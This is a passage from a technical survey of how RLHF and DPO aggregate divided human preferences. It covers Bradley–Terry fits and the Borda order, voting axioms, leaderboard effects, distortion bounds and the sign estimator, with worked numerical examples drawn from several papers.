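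The correction works best when people differ only moderately. Suppose half the population has a utility gap of 2 between A and B and the other half is indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A's win rate is then 69%. DPO infers a gap of 0.80 from this, while the corrected formula gives 1.01. If the first half has a gap of 4 instead, the average is 2 and the win rate is 74%. DPO then infers 1.05, and the corrected formula's closest estimate is 1.56.

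Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only on synthetic data, with 40 possible responses and three user types that each favoured different responses. Ordinary DPO led to compromise responses in the middle, while the best policy gave responses near the favourites of the two outer types. The correction moved the policy towards the best one, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends moved it further.

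### Labels from every type

A developer who can get a label from every user type for every pair doesn't need the approximation. Suppose there are n equally common types, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model, and type u has a utility gap of Δ_u between A and B. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are

∏_u σ(Δ_u) / σ(−Δ_u) = exp( Σ_u Δ_u ).

The logarithm of these odds is n times the average utility gap. Training DPO only on unanimous cases, with this factor of n built into its formula, therefore leads to the policy that is best for average utility as the data grow. In the last example, both types choose A 49.1% of the time and both choose B 0.9% of the time. The odds are about 55 to 1, and their logarithm is about 4. Dividing by n = 2 gives 2, the correct average utility gap.

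This approach discards every case with any disagreement, which is half of the data in this example. With ten types that each split evenly, only one case in 512 would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a loss can lead to the best policy only if it ignores the cases where user types disagree. There must be more than three types, all following the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss must depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference policy.

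A case with three types, which the theorem doesn't cover, suggests why disagreement is hard to use. If types 1 and 2 choose A and type 3 chooses B, the odds of this outcome against its exact reverse are exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₃). These odds depend on how the utility gap is divided among the types, but the policy contains information only about the average gap. A developer can still use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and relabelling the comparisons to match. This requires more training and a way to identify each annotator's type.

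To test the unanimity method on a language model, Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then measured how often the trained models ranked two responses in the same order as the average utility:

| Training method | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on anonymous labels | 89.6% | 67.4% |
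| Training on unanimous labels | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The unanimous labels improved both by 4.3 percentage points. But the simulation never had to discard a pair, because it kept drawing new labels for each one until all three types agreed. With real annotators, a developer would have to discard the disputed pairs or pay for repeated rounds of labelling. The experiment shows that unanimous labels are more informative about average utility, but it doesn't show whether they are worth the cost of collecting.

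## What a single score measures in a divided population

When a divided population's win rates don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still produces a score for every response. Pukdee and colleagues show what those scores represent. Apart from a constant, the expected training loss is proportional to the average of

KL( observed win rate ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) )

over the compared pairs, where each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry table closest to the observed one. A pair that annotators compare often has a large influence on the scores, and a pair that nobody compares has none.

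### From the closest table to the Borda order

Consider one prompt, and let w(y, y') be the share of comparisons that involve y and y'. If every response has its own free score, we can find the best scores by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. For each response y, this gives

Σ w(y, y') · σ( r(y) − r(y') ) = Σ w(y, y') · P(y ≻ y'),

with both sums over the alternatives y'. The right side is the share of all comparisons that y won, and the left side is the share that the model predicts y would win. The fitted scores therefore get each response's total number of wins right, even when they get individual pairs wrong.

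Now suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution D. Then w(y, y') is proportional to D(y) · D(y'), and dividing both sides by D(y) leaves

E[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = E[ P(y ≻ z) ],

where z is a random draw from D and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The right side is the Borda score of y, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. So a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher fitted score.

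Siththaranjan and colleagues stated this result for RLHF in 2023. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying identity to Zermelo. Shirali and colleagues prove the equivalent result for DPO, where the ratio π/π_ref follows the Borda order. The policy's probabilities may not follow that order, because a response with a low Borda score can still be common if the reference policy produces it often.

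Under these conditions, a single score ranks each response by the chance that a random person would prefer it to a random alternative. This ranking can differ from a ranking by majority votes or by average utility.

### A majority favourite that comes second

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to each other colour. But if we count each person's preference in each pair as one win, red gets 7 wins (five over green and two over blue), blue gets 6 (three over each other colour) and green gets 2 (both over blue).

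If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts red first:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each fitted win rate is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel when summed for each colour. The model even predicts that most people prefer red to blue.

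Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure, because three of the five people put blue first. There is also a case for red, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and notes the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. The rankings alone don't show whether red or blue has the higher average utility, since that depends on how strongly each person feels.

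### A compromise with the lowest average utility

Shirali and colleagues give an example with known utilities. Three equally common user types read short, medium and long summaries, and each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
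| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score because, under the logistic function, choice probability rises less than proportionally with the utility gap. Type A prefers long to medium by 3 and chooses long 95% of the time. Types B and C prefer medium to long by only 1, but each chooses medium 73% of the time. Medium therefore beats long slightly more than half the time, although the utility gaps for B and C add up to only 2.

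How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. The medium summary's fitted score is only 0.013 above the others. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, RLHF would produce the medium summary 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a policy trained on average utility. A system that generated all three summaries and kept the one with the highest score would choose the medium summary every time.

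The medium summary is also the Condorcet winner, with 50.3% against each alternative. A majority-based method would put blue first in the colour example but would still choose the medium summary here.

### Which alternatives the developer samples

A response's average utility doesn't depend on what else the developer sampled, but its Borda score does. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types have these utilities:

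| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the developer samples y1 and y2 equally often and y3 only rarely. When y3 makes up 2% of the samples, y2 has the highest Borda score. At 4%, y1 does. Responses y1 and y2 almost tie, but y1 beats y3 57% of the time and y2 beats it only 52% of the time, so a small increase in y3's share is enough to put y1 ahead. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this dependence, because the developer's sampling method determines y3's share.

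The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. If the developer samples all three responses equally often, y1 ranks above y2. Halving every utility gap inside the logistic function, so that people choose less consistently, reverses this ranking even though nobody's utilities have changed.

Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often sampling could alter the ranking of answers when opinions are realistic. They divided the participants by political leaning and used Luce's rule to estimate each group's utility for each answer from how often the group chose it. They calculated the win rates and Borda scores from these utilities, then looked for the smallest change from uniform sampling that would alter the ranking.

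Such a change existed for 306 questions, about 20% of the total, and for 136 of them it could alter which answer came first. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23) was enough.

One question, put to 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A shift of 0.2 in the sampling distribution was enough to change which answer had the highest Borda score.

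These figures are at best a rough guide, because the participants were describing themselves, not choosing between responses, and the pairwise win rates come from a model of their answers. The search also targets the most damaging shift, which a developer might never make by accident. For most questions, the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average utility. Shirali and colleagues suggest this may be because the groups often answered similarly.

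The Borda score's dependence on the alternatives can be useful. If D is the distribution of responses that the current model produces, the score measures how often people would prefer a response to what they get now. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF also achieves nearly the best possible average utility when D matches the current model's distribution.

### Duplicated responses

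A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings, so some answers appear in the sample far more often than others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. With one copy of each response, A has an average win rate of 60% and B has 57.5%, so A ranks first. Adding an exact copy of C leaves A's average at 60% but raises B's to 63%, which puts B first, because B gains a second comparison against a response it beats easily.

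*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed for near-copies of responses, which they call approximate clones. They require that adding a near-copy barely change the existing scores, and that the copy and the original get almost the same score. Standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet this requirement.

Their method weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. It weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights and adds a small penalty on large scores. In the example, the two copies of C would split the weight that C had alone, and A would stay first. The weights depend on a measure of distance between responses, so the developer must decide which differences between texts matter.

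The guarantee also assumes that win rates change smoothly with distance, so near-copies must split close to 50–50. This excludes the earlier case of an answer and the same answer with a typo, where 98% of people chose the clean version. The colour example is similar because all five people rank green immediately below red, as if it were a slightly worse copy. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green gives red five more wins and moves it into first place. Even if red and green split a single weight, red would still lead, with a weighted Borda score of 57.5% to blue's 55%.

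### Where the Borda result fails

The derivation assumed that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If some pairs come up more often than independent draws would produce, the predicted and actual totals still match, but each response faces its own mix of opponents, so the function that links scores to win rates differs between responses. With one copy each of A, B and C, A ranks first if annotators compare all pairs equally often, but B ranks first if they compare B with C more than twice as often as the other two pairs.

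The effect can be larger when the dataset is missing some pairs. If nobody compares y3 with y1 in Condorcet's example, Bradley–Terry fits the two remaining win rates perfectly and predicts that y1 beats y3 80% of the time, although the true figure is 33%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this sensitivity to which comparisons are in the dataset as a key limitation of RLHF.

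The theorem also requires the best scores to be finite, and they aren't if one response wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version avoids this problem with a small penalty on large scores.

The theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so its ranking can violate preferences that people agree on and that the Borda order would respect.

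### When everyone agrees and the model does not

If everyone prefers one response to another, and annotators compare both equally often with everything else, the Borda rule ranks the preferred one higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model with linear scores may not. A linear score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Reward models work this way when the developer freezes a language model's internal representation of the text and trains only a final layer.

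They test such models against two axioms, or basic requirements, from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers y to y', then y must rank above y'.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, then the model must produce it.

They prove that training can violate both axioms under a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. This can happen even if annotators compare every pair equally often and each person's own ranking comes from a linear score. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy found an incorrect value in the proof, but say the corrected proof still establishes the theorem (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026).

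Adding one response to the three at the core of their proof shows the problem. Suppose 90% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 2, and the other 10% give them weights of −2 and 1. Everyone answers according to their own ranking.

| Response | Features | Rank for the 90% | Rank for the 10% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2.99 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
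| c | (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| c' | (−0.02, 0.02) | 3 | 1 | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers c' to c, but the fitted model ranks c higher. The best-fitting weights are about 1.24 and 0.51. The other comparisons largely determine these weights because they involve much larger feature differences, whereas c and c' differ by only 0.02 in each feature. The model could have satisfied both axioms by using the weights of the 90%. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact win rates.

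This shows that violations are possible, but not how common they are. Developers often train the internal representation along with the final layer, which could let the model separate c' from c. But according to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy proved in 2026 that more flexible scores don't remove the problem in general, because polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

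Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of how many others they beat by majority vote, and places a response in the next position only if a linear score can rank it there without violating Pareto optimality. The rule assumes that each person's ranking comes from a linear score.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies Pareto optimality and as many majority preferences as possible given any cycles. These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can't use them on new ones. A second version also tries to reduce violations by the linear part alone. On the *Machine Deliberation* dataset, the linear part had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry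 model.

A richer representation can't reduce the error caused by disagreement that no single score can express. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part from responses that the representation doesn't distinguish and a part from win rates that no score based on that representation can reproduce.

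In the paper's example, three responses form a Condorcet cycle. A representation that merges y1 and y3 must predict an even split between them. One that separates all three responses still can't fit the cycle. The loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison in both cases, but it comes from the representation in the first case and from disagreement within the population in the second.

Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with representations of intermediate size. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains this, since a model with unlimited data and a flexible enough final layer could always give the extra features no weight.

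### The case that reward learning follows majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many voting axioms. Their answer is that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that reward learning then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. The argument has three premises:

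- Each pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label.
- The reward model can give each response any score.
- The "majority" for a pair means the majority of the labels collected, which here is a single label.

Every observed win rate is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many other responses it beat. A response that beat all the others has the most wins and comes first. If the labels are consistent with a ranking, sorting by wins recovers that ranking. (A small penalty is again needed to keep the scores finite, but it doesn't change the order.)

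The third premise limits what the theorem implies about a population. Suppose that, for each pair, we draw one of the five people in the colour example at random to label it. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and blue wins both of its 36% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and the scores are equal. So blue, which most people prefer to each of the other colours, is slightly less likely than red to come first. If one randomly drawn person labels all three pairs instead, the scores reproduce that person's ranking, and blue comes first 60% of the time.

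The second premise is also doubtful for language models, which need to generalise across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts divide people in the same way, each pair has one label, and the reward model treats the prompts alike. There are then a thousand labels for what is in effect the same pair, so the win rates are no longer 0 or 1 and the scores return to the Borda order, with red first.

Xiao and colleagues find that reward learning can violate Pareto optimality even under these premises. When the labels form a cycle, all the labels for a pair may favour a response that doesn't get the higher score. They describe the agreement with majorities as largely incidental because it results from the cost of labelling.

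For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing each pair's labels with their majority vote. If the data cover every pair, the model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue ranks first.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers already convert their labels to majority votes before training. This discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority. It also doesn't solve the problem with linear scores. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality.

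### Leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank language models by Bradley–Terry scores have the same properties, with models in place of responses. If the site draws opponents independently, the ranking matches the order of the models' average win rates against whichever models are on the leaderboard. The top model could still lose most votes against the second-place model, as red does against blue.

A developer can therefore change its competitors' order by entering more models. If A, B and C from the duplication example are language models, and C's developer enters a second, nearly identical version, B overtakes A. B also overtakes A if the site matches B with C more than twice as often as it makes the other matches. Neither would happen if Bradley–Terry were exactly right, because the gaps between scores would not depend on which opponents each model faced.

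In practice the effect is probably small for models that are far apart. Xing found only a slight misfit in Arena votes, and Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models hardly changed the order. Small differences between models deserve more caution, because a change in the field of models could reverse them even when each model has thousands of votes.

Xiao and colleagues' argument doesn't help here, since leaderboards collect many votes on each pair. A site could publish the direct win rates between leading models alongside their scores, which would show whether the top-ranked model beats its closest rivals. It could also give each family of related models a fixed total weight, so entering another version would have less effect on the ranks of models outside the family.

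## When average utility can be recovered

Suppose 70% of people value response A above response B by 1, and the other 30% value it below B by 3. If everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, so A's win rate is 52.6%. But A's average utility is 0.2 lower than B's (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). A would have the same win rate if everyone valued it above B by 0.104, and then its average utility would be higher than B's. If each person supplies one anonymous label, the labels have the same distribution in both populations, so no amount of this data can show which response has the higher average utility.

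*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the harm has no limit. If the 30% lose M instead of 3, A's average disadvantage grows without bound as M increases, but its win rate never falls below 51%, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on the labels would still score A higher.

We can infer more about average utility if there is a limit to how strongly people feel. If nobody's utility gap exceeds 5 in either direction, a win rate of 52.6% is compatible with any average gap from −0.85 to 1.27, while a win rate above about 63% guarantees that the average favours A. Without such a limit, the average could still favour B even if A's win rate were 99%.

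Shirali and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous labels can learn the ranking of responses by average utility. The result holds for two or more responses, two or more user types and any continuous noise law. They count a method as able to learn the ranking if some finite number of labels lets it do better than guessing. That number may depend on the average utilities but not on how utilities vary between people.

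One of their proofs works by diluting preferences with indifference. If everyone in a population values A above B by 1, A wins 73% of the time. If instead 90% of people are indifferent and the rest have a gap of 10, the average gap is still 1, but A's win rate falls to 55%. If 99% are indifferent and the rest have a gap of 100, it falls to 50.5%. Any ranking can be diluted this way until the labels are almost random, and a fixed number of such labels can't reveal the original ranking.

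This doesn't contradict the earlier result that anonymous comparisons of five responses generically identify two user types. That result assumes unlimited data, whereas dilution shows that no fixed amount is enough for every population. Some ambiguities about the mixture also don't affect average utility. In the earlier example, a population split between a clear ranking and indifference can have the same win rates as one split 75–25 between opposite rankings, but the two populations also have the same average utility gaps.

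### Why the average is the target

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target because many alternatives depend on information that we can't get from comparisons. Even if we know a type's choice probabilities exactly, we can identify its utilities, like scores, only up to a constant for each prompt.

The table shows two equally common types, before and after we add 5 to type 2's utilities.

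| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Utility to type 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 5 | 6 | 30 | 16 |

The max-min rule picks the response with the highest utility for its worst-off type, and Nash welfare picks the one with the highest product of utilities across types. Both switch from B to A after a change that no comparison could detect. Average utility is 0.5 higher for A both before and after the change.

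Shirali and colleagues conclude that the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant. Strictly, any increasing function of such a sum gives the same ranking, so the argument determines the order of the responses but not the gaps between them. The proof assumes that utilities can take any value in some interval, that the rule is continuous or monotone, and that it evaluates each response using only that response's utilities.

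This last assumption also allows other rules. A developer worried about the worst-off type could measure how far each response falls short of each type's favourite, and choose the response whose largest shortfall is smallest. The unknown constants then cancel. In the table, the largest shortfall is 2 for A and 3 for B, both before and after the change. Like a Borda score, this measure depends on which other responses are available. Max-min would be well defined if everyone's utilities had a common zero, such as the value of getting no answer, but comparisons can't establish that this outcome is equally bad for everyone.

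An affine rule can also give people unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues think this would need a strong justification, but they call the choice a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Aouad and colleagues instead appeal to a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that both each person's and society's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. If society also treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever everyone is, it must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities in their model concern outcomes that are certain, not gambles. How consistently someone chooses A over B may not show how much risk they would take to get A.

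### Units of choice noise

Averaging also requires a common unit. The Bradley–Terry formula measures each person's utility gaps in units of that person's own choice noise, so a gap of 3 means only that the person chooses the preferred option 95% of the time. Suppose the 30% in the opening example feel no more strongly than the 70% but have a third as much choice noise. Their choices would be the same as in that example, but in a common unit they would lose 1 instead of 3. The average would then favour A by 0.4.

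Asking people the same question many times would show how consistent their answers are, but not whether the more consistent people care more or only read more carefully. Averaging the measured utility gaps therefore gives careful annotators more influence than hasty ones who care just as much.

If each type's unit were as arbitrary as its zero, the argument against max-min would also rule out the average. For example, multiplying type 2's original utilities in the table by 10 would make B's average higher than A's. Only rules that ignore all types but one would be unaffected by such changes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting procedure satisfies a short list of basic requirements. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who traced the impossibility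 to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people and showed that a utilitarian rule becomes possible once they can.

The methods below all make such comparisons by setting the same noise level for everyone. That is partly an ethical decision, because it treats two people who choose equally consistently as having the same amount at stake.

### Data on strength of preference

If we accept a common unit, repeated answers from each person can reveal the average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats this takes. One of their methods starts from a series for a person's utility gap in terms of p, the probability that they choose A:

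log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ_k [ p^k − (1 − p)^k ] / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

With d independent answers from a person, we can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed per person therefore grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference between two average utilities. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's gap within the allowed range and then averages, needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers per person because cutting off extreme estimates biases the average.

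In the opening example, the series method wrongly favours A when each person gives up to seven answers, and correctly favours B when each gives eight or more. Real datasets have far fewer answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They also give a randomised version of the method that asks most people for only a few answers and a few people for many, so the average number per person stays constant as Δ shrinks.

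Response times could make repeats unnecessary. Echenique and colleagues model a decision as a random walk that drifts towards one response at a speed equal to the person's utility gap. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at distance b in either direction. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and stronger preferences lead to quicker answers.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, which is positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. The mean of these signed weights equals the average utility gap no matter how the gaps vary between people, so one anonymous timed choice per person is enough. The weights depend on b, which the method estimates from the response times. On synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, the method did as well as one given b, while the error of estimates from choices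 alone stopped falling.

The method assumes that everyone has the same b, and therefore the same level of choice noise. Someone who answers quickly out of carelessness would appear to have a strong preference. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers can't apply the method to the data they already have.

### How much average utility a method can lose

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how a developer with only anonymous comparisons can still try to limit the loss in average utility. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose y over y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). β is the largest possible utility gap in units of choice noise, not the strength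 of the KL penalty. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

With one comparison per person and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β it is close to β/2.

For example, suppose β is 5 and about 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. But the minority's near-certain votes for the special response exactly balance the majority's weaker tendency to vote against it, so every pair splits 50–50. The labels would look the same whichever response was special, so a method can only pick at random. With many responses, it will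 almost always pick a wrong one and achieve about 40% of the best average utility.

If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle use the links between each person's answers to find the special response. But Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Such methods include RLHF and Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average.

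Nash learning achieves the lower bound exactly. For β = 5 and any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(5(u − v)) − ½ ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers a response with utility u to one with utility v with probability σ(5(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function. Then σ(5(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v. Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and v their utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least 0, because no policy beats the Nash policy in more than half of comparisons. The average of the right side is therefore also at least 0, so the highest average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, times the Nash policy's.

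The results below are for β = 5. When there is a KL limit, the comparison is with the best policy within the same limit.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF, with the two responses drawn independently | More than 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

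RLHF does much worse with a KL limit because the limit can force a choice between responses whose scores come mainly from comparisons with other responses. Suppose 97% of people give responses a, b and c utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% give them 0, 1 and 0. Almost every comparison involves c, which usually wins, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% of the time, compared with 3.2%). RLHF therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps c rare, the trained policy mostly chooses b. The average utility of a is 0.19 and that of b is 0.03, a ratio of about 6. When β is 10, a similar population gives a ratio of about 500.

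*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the reference policy produces. In the example with β = 10, c must make up more than 99.99% of the responses sampled for comparison, although the reference policy hardly ever produces it. For RLHF with limits on extreme scores and a representative range of KL penalties, Oko and colleagues find that distortion grows in proportion to β · B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the log of the ratio between a response's probability of being sampled for comparison and its probability under the reference policy. If these probabilities match, distortion is at most a constant times β, the same order as for Nash learning.

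This result answers a question that Gölz and colleagues left open, and it makes the exponential result much less worrying for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses have less protection. RLHF and Nash learning may still differ by a constant factor, and the loss that every method shares remains.

A distortion ratio depends on where utility is set to zero, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 1 to every utility in the 20–80 example changes no choices but lowers the ratio of the averages from 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions than for measuring how badly off people are.

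Knowing something about each user can also reduce the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can respond differently to members of different groups. With enough data, it achieves the Nash learning bound within every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. The bound can't improve if group membership is unrelated to preferences, but it approaches 1 if nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the policy can always give. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

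### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting how people may differ. They use the random-coefficients model, in which each person puts their own weights on a response's features, and first show how standard training goes wrong. If the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's weights. Each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing one response over the other. Since p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for someone who splits 73–27 and about 0.05 for someone who splits 95–5, people who are more certain have less influence on the fit.

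Aouad and colleagues' formula caps the influence of people with the strongest preferences but does not reduce it to zero, so their statement that these people are ignored in the limit is too strong. If someone's utility gaps are typically about 1, multiplying them by ten nearly doubles that person's effect on the fit. In a true average, the effect would be ten times as large.

Their alternative assumes that preferences are symmetric around the average, so each departure from the average is as common as its opposite. Normally distributed weights, which economists often assume, satisfy this. The win rate then shows which response has the higher average utility. A random person's utility gap between the two responses is m + e, where m is the average gap and e is that person's departure from it. If m is 0, a gap of e is as common as a gap of −e, so the probability of choosing the first response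 averages ½ across people. Raising m raises everyone's probability of choosing the first response, so its win rate is above ½ exactly when m is positive.

For general utilities, Aouad and colleagues assume that each response's utilities are symmetric, but the proof requires the gaps between two responses' utilities to be symmetric. Condorcet's three groups can meet the first condition without the second. If each group's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, every response's utilities are symmetric around the same average of 1. Yet each response beats the next one in the cycle 52.7% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in the random-coefficients model, because symmetric weights make the gaps symmetric too.

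Standard training can fail even when the gaps are symmetric. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, half of people give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature has no effect on average utility. But the half with smaller weights make less certain choices, which gives them more influence on the fit. With standard normal features, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the second feature about 23% as much weight as the first.

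The sign estimator replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of errors, so it chooses the scores that agree with as many labels as possible, regardless of the size of the score gaps. If symmetry holds and feature differences vary continuously in every direction around zero, the estimator would recover the direction of the average weights from unlimited data. Their overall size remains unknown, so the developer still has to choose how far the policy should move from the reference policy.

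The estimated direction's error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. When a method estimates the whole distribution of weights, its error shrinks at a rate closer to n^(−1/d) for d features, so with ten features, halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. Finding the scores with the fewest errors is also computationally hard, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

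Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 digital twins, AI personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities and used the average of these functions as the correct answer. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator cut the share of pairs ordered differently from the average from about 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true weights from 63° to 41°. When they made the differences between the personas' utilities about 3.5 times as large (twelve times the variance), standard training ordered 18% of pairs differently from the average and the sign estimator 11%.

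The test used personas whose preferences were not made symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption doesn't hold exactly. But a language model imitating people may understate how much real people differ, and the test can't show whether the measured utilities are comparable between people. An angle of 41° also leaves considerable room for error.

### Whether the data can reveal asymmetry

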